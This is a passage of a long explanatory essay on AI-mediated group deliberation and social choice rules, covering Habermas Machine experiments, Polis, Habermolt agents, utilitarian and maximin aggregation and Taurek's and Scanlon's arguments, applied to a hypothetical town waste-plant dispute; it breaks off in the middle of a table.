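To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six people and randomly made one person in each group the mediator. They trained the mediators and paid them a generous bonus whenever the group preferred their statement. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the machine, and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. They also agreed more strongly with the machine's statements, even after the researchers controlled for those statements being longer.

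This is a modest lead over amateurs, and it doesn't show how the machine would compare with a professional mediator. But the machine ran on Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model far weaker than current ones. A separate panel of 155 readers judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view, but saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view.

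The critiques improved the statements. Members preferred the revised winner to the initial winner about two thirds of the time. That might have been only because they had put more work into it, so the researchers ran another 50 groups in which everyone wrote critiques, but the machine drafted some of the new statements without using them. Members still ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

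The groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on one side of an issue from the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and an evenly split group scores 0. After mediation, the score rose by about 8 points on average. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

In 75 comparison groups, people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and division did not change. Mediation therefore reduced division more than reading alone did. But the comparison groups didn't discuss anything either, so the experiment can't show whether AI mediation works better than an ordinary conversation. In an exploratory analysis, division fell by a similar amount when the group preferred the human mediator's statement, which suggests that the method matters more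 than the AI.

Division may fall only because members of the minority gave way. The original majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, and seeing more statements that leaned towards the majority did not make people more likely to move towards it. But a resident who lives near the site and comes to support the full plant after reading a persuasive statement will still lose 20 points if the town builds it. The AI should record that she changed her mind and still count her loss.

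The last experiment was a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They considered nine questions in three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023, without the expert evidence that real assemblies usually hear.

Division fell about as much as in the earlier groups. On five questions, there was some evidence that people in separate groups moved in the same direction. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Nobody's home or income depended on these discussions, and the 2026 review leaves open whether people would take part in good faith if the political stakes were real.

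### How the researchers measured minority influence

Tessler and colleagues tested whether the machine favoured the majority by placing the opinions and group statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree". They used a sentence encoder, a program that turned each text into a list of 768 numbers representing its meaning. For each question, they found the direction from disagreement to agreement and calculated how far along it each text lay.

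They then treated each group statement as a mixture of the two sides' opinions:

statement's position = (1 − w) × majority's position + w × minority's position

The weight w measures the minority's influence. If the majority's opinions lie at 1 and the minority's at 0, a statement at 0.71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. A weight of 0 would mean the statement matched the majority's position exactly.

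The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and its weight in the first statements was also 0.29. In the revised statements its weight rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03, so the increase is probably real but not precisely measured. The researchers think the first draft appeals to the majority, the minority criticises it, and the revision then moves towards the critics.

These results are good evidence that an AI mediator can respond to dissent. But they are averages over many discussions, so they don't guarantee that it will respond to a particular group's dissent. If half the statements gave the minority a weight of 0.72 and the other half gave it a weight of zero, the average would still be 0.36.

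The line also shows which side a text takes but not why. Suppose one resident opposes the full plant because it would worsen her asthma, and others oppose it because it is ugly. A statement that moved towards the opponents by promising a nicer building could score well without mentioning asthma. The line is a rough measure even of sides, since the positions of people's written opinions on it explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly they said they agreed or disagreed.

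A greater problem is that influence in proportion to numbers gives too little weight to someone with an exceptional loss. A lone objector is a fifth of a group of five but only 1% of a town of 100, and if critiques raised that weight by as much as they did in the experiment, it would reach only about 1.2%. A group that needs a firm guarantee has to get it from the selection rule. One such rule is the proportional veto core, which lets every subgroup block a share of the options in proportion to its size and keeps only those that remain.

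The experiments did not test groups larger than five. For larger groups, the 2026 review proposes working in tiers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would find a statement for each table, then combine those statements ten at a time until one remained. Residents could check each stage more easily than a single summary of 1,000 opinions.

The seating would matter a great deal to a minority. If people were assigned at random to tables of ten, those living near the waste plant would typically number two or three per table and be outnumbered at almost every one, so their objection might be dropped in the first round. If they sat together, their statement would reach the next round unchanged.

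### Scoring statements by support in every opinion group

Polis, an online platform that has informed ride-hailing policy in Taiwan, gives minorities more influence by counting each group's votes separately. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software then sorts people into opinion groups, which The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* defines as sets of participants who tend to agree with each other. A bridging score measures how much support a statement has across these groups, so a statement popular with only one group scores low.

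To calculate Polis's score, the software first estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with the statement:

estimated agreement = (number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who vote + 2)

It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups. The Computational Democracy Project explains that the added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted and stop a few votes from producing an extreme result.

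Suppose the far and near residents form two opinion groups, and each person agrees with any plan that is better for them than no change. The four plans would score as follows.

| Plan | Far residents | Near residents | Bridging score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full plant | 76/77 | 1/27 | 0.04 |
| B: plant with filters | 76/77 | 1/27 | 0.04 |
| C: smaller plant | 76/77 | 26/27 | 0.95 |
| D: remote site | 76/77 | 26/27 | 0.95 |

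The 25 near residents are only a quarter of the voters, but they can block a plan because they are one of two groups. This protects them much more than the Schulze rule would. But the score still doesn't account for intensity. A and B get the same score even though each near resident would lose five times as much under A, and even a tiny loss would have been enough to block B.

The protection also depends on the software identifying the objectors as a group. Suppose three near residents with asthma had also objected to C. The near group's estimated agreement would fall only from 26/27 to 23/27, and C would still score 0.84. People with a rare and serious problem may vote like their neighbours on everything else, which gives the software no basis for putting them in a separate group.

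Another method scores a statement by its lowest agreement rate in any group instead of multiplying the groups' rates. A statement with the support of 90% of one group and 50% of another scores 0.45 by multiplication and 0.50 by the lowest rate. A statement with 70% and 60% scores 0.42 and 0.60. The first statement ranks higher by multiplication but lower by the lowest rate, because using the lowest rate gives more weight to the less satisfied group.

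*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that judged each statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. This test becomes harder to pass as the organisers add groups, such as those based on age, gender or religious observance. A statement that bridges the main division may fail because a model predicts, perhaps wrongly, that one small subgroup will dislike it. The project therefore also accepted statements that did well under the algorithm behind Community Notes, a fact-checking feature on the social network X. That algorithm looks for support that doesn't depend on which side people usually take.

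For the waste plant, the town could define some groups in advance by what they stand to lose, such as people with lung disease or people living within 200 metres of the plant. It would need to ask these people directly instead of relying on predictions, because a wrong guess about a small group could decide the result.

### When AI agents deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still requires people to write, read and vote. Habermolt, a public website launched by researchers in 2026, lets AI agents do this for them. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent interviews its user and keeps a written record of the user's views. The agent periodically looks for new discussions and joins those it has enough information for. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own if an important position is missing. The Schulze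 rule then picks the winning statement from the rankings.

Letting agents add statements could help a minority, since no central model decides which positions make the list. But the site places each new statement in the middle of every agent's existing ranking until that agent next checks. If someone proposed moving the waste plant closer to the near residents, those residents' agents would appear neutral about it until they checked.

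The agents' opinions also resembled one another more than they should have. Opinions that agents wrote without consulting their users had an average similarity score of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those written after an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the users who gave those interviews may have differed from the rest. Still, agents seem to give the model's usual answer when they lack specific information, and that answer is unlikely to mention a loss that affects only a few people.

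Users can correct anything an agent has done in their name, and the site emails them each week about the action most likely to misrepresent them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site revised one. The others may have been satisfied, or they may not have looked. A town that let agents speak for residents should therefore not assume that residents who make no corrections approve, especially those living near the plant.

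AI agents may also agree too readily with each other. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used AI agents to recreate 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle, starting each agent with one participant's pre-discussion answer. The AI groups reached full consensus more often than the human groups, by about 34 percentage points with one type of model and 44 with another. About a fifth of the people had never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did, but the gap remained when Shao compared groups with similar participation. The size of the gap may differ for a dispute with no correct answer, such as one over a waste plant, but the result is still a good reason not to replace a real discussion with a simulated one.

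*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI in live conversations, in which groups of three worked on dividing money among charities. The average score for feeling heard was 4.5 without an AI facilitator and 4.4 with either of two kinds of AI facilitation. The AI guided the conversation instead of drafting statements, so this is not a test of the Habermas Machine, but it suggests that adding an AI to a discussion is not enough to make people feel more heard.

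### Whether agreement is the right goal

Some critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine more than to its performance. Tessler and colleagues wrote that, according to Habermas, agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, calls this a misunderstanding and reads Habermas as saying that people who argue in good faith must be open to agreement but don't have to reach it, and that any result must remain open to challenge.

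Palomo Hernández argues that the machine turns this openness into a requirement. Its designers judge it by how much agreement it produces, so a discussion that revealed irreconcilable interests would count as a failure. Participants also cannot answer one another's arguments, and the designers choose the questions with the help of a language model. The choice of question could matter as much as the drafting. If the town asked how to make the full plant acceptable, people who wanted a different site would have lost before the discussion began.

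Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but raises similar doubts about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces and whose moral views it includes. Sætra, in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, asks whether the machine finds only a compromise in wording and leaves the underlying tensions unresolved. The experiments did not measure whether people came to trust or respect those they disagreed with. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) adds that high rankings show that a model can write statements people like, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether people have considered one another's perspectives.

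In the 2026 review, Tessler and colleagues define common ground loosely, as claims that people accept for the purposes of a discussion even if they don't deeply believe them. This definition bears on these critics' objections, though the review is not a reply to them. A statement could record that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another, which would give a later vote or negotiation a clearer agenda. Tessler and colleagues treat the machine's drafts as proposals that people can reject, and they point out that writing privately may help people say what they really think without worrying about others' reactions.

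This loose definition counts against the claim that the machine must hide conflict, since a statement can describe one. Another of Palomo Hernández's charges, that the machine follows a utilitarian logic, is weak because it relies mainly on the 2022 predecessor, which averaged predicted agreement. But the critics are right about the incentives, because the researchers trained the machine to write statements that people endorse, and a sentence naming an unresolved conflict will survive only if enough people like it. The procedure also always produces a winner, even if every candidate is unacceptable to someone. The town could add "We do not agree" to the list of candidates and report how many people ranked it above the winner, and who they were.

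Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a more thorough change. Every candidate statement would have to include at least one minority critique and a line naming the conflicts that remain. A statement's selection score would fall if it left out a critique that someone had flagged as important, however few people had made it. Participants could also challenge any clause that misrepresented them. The design still needs testing. Its penalty depends on text similarity, so a statement could avoid it by mentioning a complaint without addressing it.

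A mediator could also question the majority instead of drafting for it. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), four people discuss which employee to promote. One model summarises any position that at least two of them share, and a second politely asks the group to reconsider parts of it. For the waste plant, such a system could ask the far residents whether gaining 2 points each justifies a loss of 16 points for each near resident, which is the difference between A and B. A near resident might find that question hard to raise when three quarters of the group disagrees with her.

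### Agreement on wording and agreement on who bears the cost

Even a statement that everyone sincerely endorses may not address the main dispute. The table shows three statements an AI mediator might draft for the waste plant, again assuming that people agree to anything that is better for them than no change.

| Statement | Who could agree | Plans that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| The town needs a modern waste plant that respects its neighbours. | All 100 residents | A, B, C or D, depending on the reader |
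| The town should build the plant with filters. | The 75 far residents | B |
| The town should build a plant that leaves nobody worse off than today. | All 100 residents | C or D |

The first statement would rank well but would not settle which plan to build. A near resident could endorse it thinking of the remote site, while a far resident endorsed it thinking of the plant with filters. For the near resident, the difference between those plans is 6 points, or 600 euros a year. If the council then built the plant with filters and cited unanimous support for the statement, the near resident would have good reason to feel cheated.

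Low and colleagues found some evidence of a trade-off between broad support and practical detail in group statements. They compared ten ways of producing a statement in ten Habermolt discussions and had two language models judge the results. Habermolt's usual method produced the most representative statements, but they scored only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. Statements from a single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. The judges disagreed sharply about whether these specific statements were representative. One preferred them to a standard summary in 26% of its clear verdicts and the other in 87%, so it is unclear how much being specific reduces representativeness.

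Vague wording doesn't reliably win support across groups either. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) compared the ambiguity of statements in four Polis discussions with their support in whichever of two opinion groups liked them less. More ambiguous statements won no more support, and in some discussions they won less, which may be because people distrust a sentence that could mean anything. The third statement about the waste plant fits this finding, because it rules out two of the four plans and everyone can still accept it.

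The mediator should therefore list the plans that fit each draft, with the gains and losses each would bring to each group. Residents could then endorse a plan knowing who would lose from it, and anyone who had agreed only to the wording could withdraw. The mediator should also ask the people with the most to lose to confirm their support separately, because if 97 out of 100 residents sign, the three who didn't may be those people.

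Mediation could in this way lead the town to C or D, which nobody would oppose if the only alternative were no change. But the 75 far residents may not accept that comparison, since B would give each of them 2 points more than C. Choosing B, however, would take 5 points from each of 25 other people. Better drafting can make this conflict clear to everyone, but the town will still need a rule to settle it.

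## Adding up gains and losses

If a conflict remains after mediation, the most direct way to settle it is to add up the gains and losses under each option and choose the largest total. This is the utilitarian rule. For the waste plant, the totals are:

| Option | 75 far residents | 25 near residents | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full plant | +600 | −500 | 100 |
| B: plant with filters | +450 | −100 | 350 |
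| C: smaller plant | +300 | +25 | 325 |
| D: remote site | +225 | +50 | 275 |
| N: no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The plant with filters (B) wins, as it did earlier when residents claimed their true points, although it leaves each near resident worse off than today. In a move from A to B, the far residents lose 150 points in total and the near residents gain 400, so A loses even though it is the majority's favourite. In a move from B to C, the far residents would lose another 150 points and the near residents would gain only 125, even though each near resident would gain more than each far resident would lose.

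Language models seem to lean towards adding up gains and losses without being told to. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) found that models allocating resources default to a strongly utilitarian approach, which often produces severe inequality.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known formal argument for adding up utilities comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It concerns choices between lotteries, which give each option some probability of happening. As Peitler and Schlag restate it, the theorem has three assumptions:

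- Each person ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
- The planner who chooses for the group also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent too.

It follows that the planner's utility for any option must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice:

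planner's utility = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but later authors have proved the result in several ways. A small example shows why it holds. Suppose option x gives Ann 10 and Ben 0, option y gives Ann 0 and Ben 10, and option z gives them 5 each. Ann and Ben are both indifferent between z and a coin toss between x and y, because the toss gives each of them an expected 5. The planner must then be indifferent too, and so must value z halfway between x and y. The planner therefore cannot give z a bonus for treating Ann and Ben equally. Applying the same reasoning to every possible lottery rules out everything except weighted sums.

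People who care about equality object that the coin toss always leaves one person with 10 and the other with nothing. The economist Peter Diamond raised a related objection in 1967. If only Ann or Ben can have some good, tossing a coin for it seems fairer than giving it to Ann. But a planner who ranks lotteries by expected utility, and who thinks either outcome equally good, sees no advantage in the toss. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Diamond's article in a long debate about the theorem's ethical meaning and its treatment of distribution. A defender of Harsanyi can reply that people's utilities should already reflect any objection they have to unequal treatment, but this reply works only if the AI has asked them about it.

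Real decisions never meet the theorem's assumptions exactly, but *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the planner's utility is still close to a weighted sum when those assumptions nearly hold.

### Why the weights matter so much

The theorem doesn't say what the weights should be. If the planner must also prefer any option that is better for someone and worse for nobody, every weight has to be positive, but any positive weights will do. Suppose each far resident has a weight of 1 and all the near residents share some other weight. The winner then depends on that weight:

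| Weight of each near resident | Winner |
|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | A: full plant |
| Between 0.375 and 1.2 | B: plant with filters |
| Between 1.2 and 3 | C: smaller plant |
| Above 3 | D: remote site |

A planner could therefore satisfy all of Harsanyi's conditions and recommend any of the four plans.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) adds a requirement that the planner treat people symmetrically, which gives everyone's utility equal weight and yields the plain sum. It uses this result to justify training language models to maximise the total utility of their users. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on the same scale. Harsanyi's utilities represent only people's choices between lotteries, and those choices don't establish a common scale. In a real town, the AI would need other evidence to establish one.

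### Relative utilitarianism

Relative utilitarianism sets the weights without such evidence. It rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1, and then adds them up:

rescaled utility = (utility − worst utility) ÷ (best utility − worst utility)

For the waste plant, this rescales the far residents' range of 8 points and the near residents' range of 22 points to the same length.

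| Option | Each far resident | Each near resident | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A: full plant | 1.00 | 0.00 | 75.0 |
| B: plant with filters | 0.75 | 0.73 | 74.4 |
| C: smaller plant | 0.50 | 0.95 | 61.4 |
| D: remote site | 0.38 | 1.00 | 53.1 |
| N: no change | 0.00 | 0.91 | 22.7 |

The full plant now wins narrowly, although the near residents oppose it more than anything else on the list. Rescaling makes a point worth 1/8 to a far resident and only 1/22 to a near resident. This gives each near resident 0.36 times the weight of a far resident, just below the 0.375 at which A and B would tie. Rescaling prevents people from gaining influence by inflating all their figures, but, like ratings from 0 to 10, it hides the near residents' larger stakes.

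Peitler and Schlag derive relative utilitarianism from conditions similar to Arrow's by relaxing one of two axioms. The first, their version of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, excludes people's feelings about unavailable options. The second, menu independence, requires that removing one available option not change the ranking of the rest.

Relaxing menu independence gives a version that rescales each person's utilities between their best and worst available options, as in the table. Relaxing the other axiom gives a version that uses the best and worst of all conceivable options instead.

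The equal weights come from a thought experiment in the proof, with several options that are each best for one person and worst for everyone else. Peitler and Schlag's axioms require the planner to be indifferent between these options, so moving a person from their worst option to their best must count the same whoever that person is. In the town, this makes 8 points for a far resident equal to 22 for a near resident. Relative utilitarianism therefore does compare people's gains and losses, but the comparison rests on a fixed convention, not evidence.

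The version based on available options can also produce odd reversals when a losing plan is dropped. If the town removed the remote site from its list, the near residents' range would shrink from 22 points to 21. The plant with filters would then score 75.3 and beat the full plant, which would stay at 75.0. So keeping the remote site, which the near residents like but which finishes only fourth, makes the rule choose the plan they like least. Peitler and Schlag defend some dependence on the list with an example from Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest politely leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. Manners may explain the guest's choice, but nothing similar explains why the remote site should count in favour of the full plant.

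With only two options, everyone who has a preference scores one option 1 and the other 0, so this version becomes majority rule. It would choose A over B by 75 to 25. In Pearce's example of the five children, it would let the sick child die to give each of the others one more toy.

The version based on conceivable options can avoid this. Suppose the AI also considers building the full plant beside the far residents, so that each of them would lose 20 points and each near resident would gain 8. Everyone's utilities would then have the same range of 28 points, and B would win, as it does under the plain sum. If nobody thought of that option, A would still win. The theorem assumes at least 2n + 4 conceivable options for n people, or 204 for this town, but someone still has to decide which options to include.

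Rescaling is easier to justify when people's figures differ for reasons unrelated to how much they have at stake. Peitler and Schlag describe a firm that charges students $20 and adults $35, or charges everyone $30 if the law forbids separate prices. The single price raises the total benefit to consumers from $71,250 to $82,500 but cuts the students' share from $10,000 to $2,500. After rescaling, the students' utility falls from 0.25 to about 0.06, while the adults' rises from 0.25 to about 0.33. If the two groups are equally large, separate prices give the higher rescaled total. If the students' figures are low because they have little money, rescaling seems fairer than adding up dollars. For the waste plant, where the figures reflect real differences in what people would lose, the AI should use the plain sum.

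### Extra weight for the worse off

A planner may also deliberately give more weight to people who are already badly off, on the view that a loss matters more to them. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* (2025) uses a formula called a generalised Gini function, which ranks people from worst off to best off under each option, multiplies the first person's utility by 1, the second's by ρ, the third's by ρ² and so on, then adds the results. If ρ is 1, the total is the plain sum of everyone's utilities, and as ρ approaches 0, it approaches the utility of the worst-off person alone.

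If everyone in the town starts equally well off, the near residents are the worst off under all four plans. B then wins if ρ is above about 0.996, C wins between 0.976 and 0.996, and D wins below that. At 0.99, each person counts only 1% less than the next worse-off person, but over 100 people these reductions multiply until the worst-off person counts 2.7 times as much as the best-off, which is enough to make C win. Anyone who sets such a number for an AI should check which decisions it changes, because its effect is hard to judge from its size.

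Maximin is the extreme case, in which the planner chooses the option that is best for whoever ends up worst off. The lowest utility is −20 under A, −4 under B, 1 under C, 2 under D and 0 under N, so maximin picks D, the remote site. AI researchers often call the rule Rawlsian, although the philosopher John Rawls proposed his version for a society's basic institutions, not for single decisions. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) describes maximin's focus on the worst-off person as extreme and mentions softer versions, such as leximin. In its standard form, leximin compares the second-worst-off people if the worst-off are tied.

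Maximin protects the near residents better than any other rule so far, but it ignores how much everyone else loses. Moving from C to D takes a point from each of the 75 far residents and gives a point to each of the 25 near residents. Maximin would require that move even if there were 75,000 far residents. If a single resident would be slightly worse off under every plan, maximin would also choose no change, even though the other 99 would all gain from C or D.

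Another way to favour equality is to subtract a penalty for differences between people. This is riskier, because with a heavy enough penalty the highest score would also go to making no change, which gives everyone exactly 0, even though every resident prefers both C and D to that. Giving extra weight to the worse off can't cause this mistake, because an option that is better for everyone always scores higher.

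If the AI has only rankings, it can't calculate these sums and has to rely on voting rules that approximate them. *Optimal Voting* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found the Borda count best for expected total welfare among rules that give points for each place in a ranking. It links concern for the worst off to a rule under which each person votes against one option. If a first place earns four points and a last place none, the Borda count would choose A for the waste plant, with 300 points to B's 250. If each person voted against one option instead, the near residents would vote against A and the far residents against N, leaving B, C and D tied. A rule that does well on average can fail when a few people have unusually large losses.

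### Choosing group statements by total or lowest agreement

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an AI system that Bakker and colleagues built and used to test several of these rules. The system, the predecessor of the Habermas Machine, used a welfare function to combine the members' predicted agreement with each draft statement. The researchers tried functions ranging from a utilitarian one, which averaged everyone's agreement, to a Rawlsian one, which used only the lowest agreement in the group. Switching between them made no reliable difference.

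The choice of rule can still matter. The functions can give different results only if one draft has the highest average and another has the highest minimum, which may seldom happen when the same model wrote all the drafts. The plans for the waste plant differ much more, so the best plan under the plain sum is not the best under maximin.

In 2024, the Habermas Machine used predicted rankings instead. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a mediator could also account for uncertainty by considering a range of possible preferences for each person, not just a single best guess. This would matter for a resident who might have severe asthma. If a plan had a one in ten chance of adding 50 points to her loss, the AI should add 5 points to her expected loss, while a single best guess would add nothing.

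Later work has returned to choosing the statement that is best for the least satisfied person. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives a language model one member's opinion and measures how unlikely the model would be to write the group statement if it were expressing that opinion perfectly. It repeats this for every member and judges the statement by the worst result. This applies maximin to wording, but it treats the person whose opinion fits the text least well as the least satisfied, so someone who writes mildly about a serious loss could score as satisfied.

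### Averaging people's moral preferences

A different approach learns what each person values and then averages the results into one set of values for the AI. The best-known example used data from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, turned 18 million answers from 1.3 million people into a system that could choose between any such outcomes:

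1. Each visitor compares pairs of outcomes, described by 23 features such as the number of people who would die and whether they were crossing legally.
2. Software estimates how much weight the visitor gives to each feature.
3. The system averages these weights across all the visitors.
4. When it faces a new dilemma, it scores each outcome using the average weights and picks the highest.

In 3,000 test dilemmas with two outcomes each, the average model's choice matched a Borda count based on the individual models 98.2% of the time. With ten outcomes, it matched 95.1% of the time. A Borda count with two outcomes is the same as majority rule, so the first figure mainly shows that averaging reproduces the majority's choice. The individual models were also rough, because each visitor had made only about 14 comparisons. In a simulation, even 30 comparisons per person led to the right group choice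 only 84.3% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that using features such as gender was contentious and that the data contained nothing about degrees of harm, which is needed to identify an exceptionally large loss.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined what averaging does to a minority. Their model has two groups, and everyone within a group has the same values. A group's weights form an arrow, and an option scores higher the further it lies in the arrow's direction. Both arrows have the same length, so a group that cares more has no extra influence. If options are equally likely to lie in any direction, the groups disagree more often as the angle between their arrows grows, from half of all pairs of options at right angles to every pair when the arrows point in opposite directions.

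The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows but closer to the majority's. The minority wins a dispute whenever the average takes its side, which gives:

minority's share of disputes = angle from the majority's arrow to the average ÷ angle between the two groups' arrows

For a minority of 25%, the same share as the near residents, the formula gives these results if everyone answers honestly:

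| Angle between the groups | Pairs they disagree on | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---:|---:|
| 30° | 17% | 24.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 20.5% |
| 150° | 83% | 8.8% |
| 170° | 94% | 2.9% |

Under averaging, the minority always wins less than a quarter of the disputes, and its share falls as the disagreement deepens. When the groups are close, the minority's arrow turns the average towards it. When they are nearly opposed, the minority's arrow mostly cancels part of the majority's, which shortens the average but hardly changes its direction.

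The result is worse if people answer strategically. Suppose the majority's true arrow points east and the minority's points north. If the majority reports an arrow about 19.5° south of east, the average of the two groups' reports points east, and the majority wins every dispute. Neither group could then do better by changing its report, and neither chooses its report at random, so this is a pure-strategy equilibrium. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute in any pure-strategy equilibrium, because whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that moves the average to its own true values.

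With a 25% minority, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists whenever the angle between the groups is below about 160.5°. If the groups are more opposed than that, one of them can always gain by changing its report, so the outcome never settles. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members needn't coordinate if they know the groups' sizes and the direction of the average. Visitors to a website about car accidents would be unlikely to know these things or act on them, but organised residents in a series of local decisions might. The result for honest answers is a more serious concern because it doesn't depend on anyone misreporting.

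Averaging is still used to combine stakeholders' values. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) offers it as one option, after scaling each person's weights to the same length, and notes that the result maximises the sum of the scaled utilities. It adds that designers could use rules that give more attention to fairness or discourage strategic answers.

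Feffer and colleagues consider two such alternatives. One takes the median of the reported weights for each feature instead of the average. In their model this removes the reason to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. The other is randomised dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's values. Nobody gains by lying, and a 25% minority wins 25% of disputes on average. Critics object that this leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone except the person picked. Feffer and colleagues doubt that any voting rule alone can reconcile conflicting values, and recommend combining voting with discussion.

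For the waste plant, letting a randomly picked resident decide would give the full plant a 75% chance and the remote site a 25% chance. Each near resident would face an expected loss of 14.5 points, compared with a certain loss of 4 from the plant with filters. Winning a proportional share of the time could help the near residents over many decisions, but the town will build this plant only once.

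## Whether many small gains can outweigh a few grave losses

Under the plain sum, enough small gains will outweigh any loss, however grave. The full plant (A) lost to the plant with filters (B) when 75 people lived far from the site. If 201 did, their extra gain from A would be 402 points, just over the near residents' extra loss of 400, and A would win even though each near resident would lose as much as before. When an AI advises a large city or a national government, the group that gains will often be large enough for this to happen.

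Philosophers call adding up different people's gains and losses "aggregation". Giving extra weight to the worse off raises the number of small gains needed to outweigh a grave loss, but enough small gains still can. *How Do People Balance Death against Lesser Burdens?* (Luptakova and Voorhoeve, 2023) gives an example from health policy, which often measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in full health. Suppose a very mild ailment deprives a person of a thousandth of a QALY every year from age 20 until they die at 80. Under standard cost-effectiveness analysis, 1,000 such cases count as much as the death of one 20-year-old who would otherwise have lived to 80 in good health. A Norwegian proposal gives the largest health burdens three times the weight of small ones, which raises the number to 3,000.

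### Taurek's doubt that numbers count

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, Taurek (1977) argues that the number of people affected does not matter in itself. He imagines owning a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance of living, and he would do the same if the five were fifty. Taurek has David answer the common objection that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose as much by dying as David would, but nobody would suffer a loss five times as great as his. Taurek likewise argues that many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone having a migraine.

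This is a reason to look at each person's loss separately, but it doesn't reliably protect whoever has the most to lose. Taurek thinks a bystander may save one stranger's arm instead of another stranger's life, because the arm's owner would be allowed to make that choice and a third party may take the owner's side. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, asks whether some difference between the bystander and the owner could undermine this argument. An obvious difference is that the owner would be giving up his own arm. An AI recommending a waste plan has nothing of its own at stake, so it can't rely on the permission people have to look after themselves.

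Taurek treats public resources differently. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and the one Coast Guard ship can reach only one end in time. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north, because the ship belongs to all the islanders and they could have agreed beforehand to save as many people as possible. That policy gives each of them the best chance of rescue, but only if they don't know where they will be when the volcano erupts. If most islanders live permanently in the north, the southerners know that the policy will leave them behind, and they could fairly demand to pay less for the ship or to receive some benefit elsewhere.

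The near residents are in the same position as the southerners. They already know where they live, so the AI can't tell them that a policy of adding up gains offers them the same prospects as everyone else, unless other decisions are likely to go their way.

### Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also starts from individuals but gives priority to the person with the most serious objection. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he proposed that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. The objection has to concern how the principle would affect that person's own life and stand up against other people's reasons for wanting the principle. Scanlon compared these objections one person at a time, so small ones could never combine to outweigh a large one.

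His best-known example concerns Jones, who is lying in the transmitter room of a television station with electrical equipment on his arm. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks. To free him, the station would have to stop broadcasting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if he waits. No single viewer would lose anything comparable to Jones's pain, so the station should free him at once, however many people are watching. In the blog post *Philosophers and the World Cup*, Bertram (2006) doubts that the example appeals to a commonly held conviction.

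To apply one-by-one comparison to the waste plant, the AI could measure each resident's complaint about a plan by how much worse off they would be than under their best option. It would then choose the plan whose largest complaint is smallest, which is called the minimax complaint rule.

| Option | Complaint of each far resident | Complaint of each near resident | Largest complaint |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
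| A: full plant | 0 | 22 | 22 |
| B: plant with filters | 2 | 6 | 6 |
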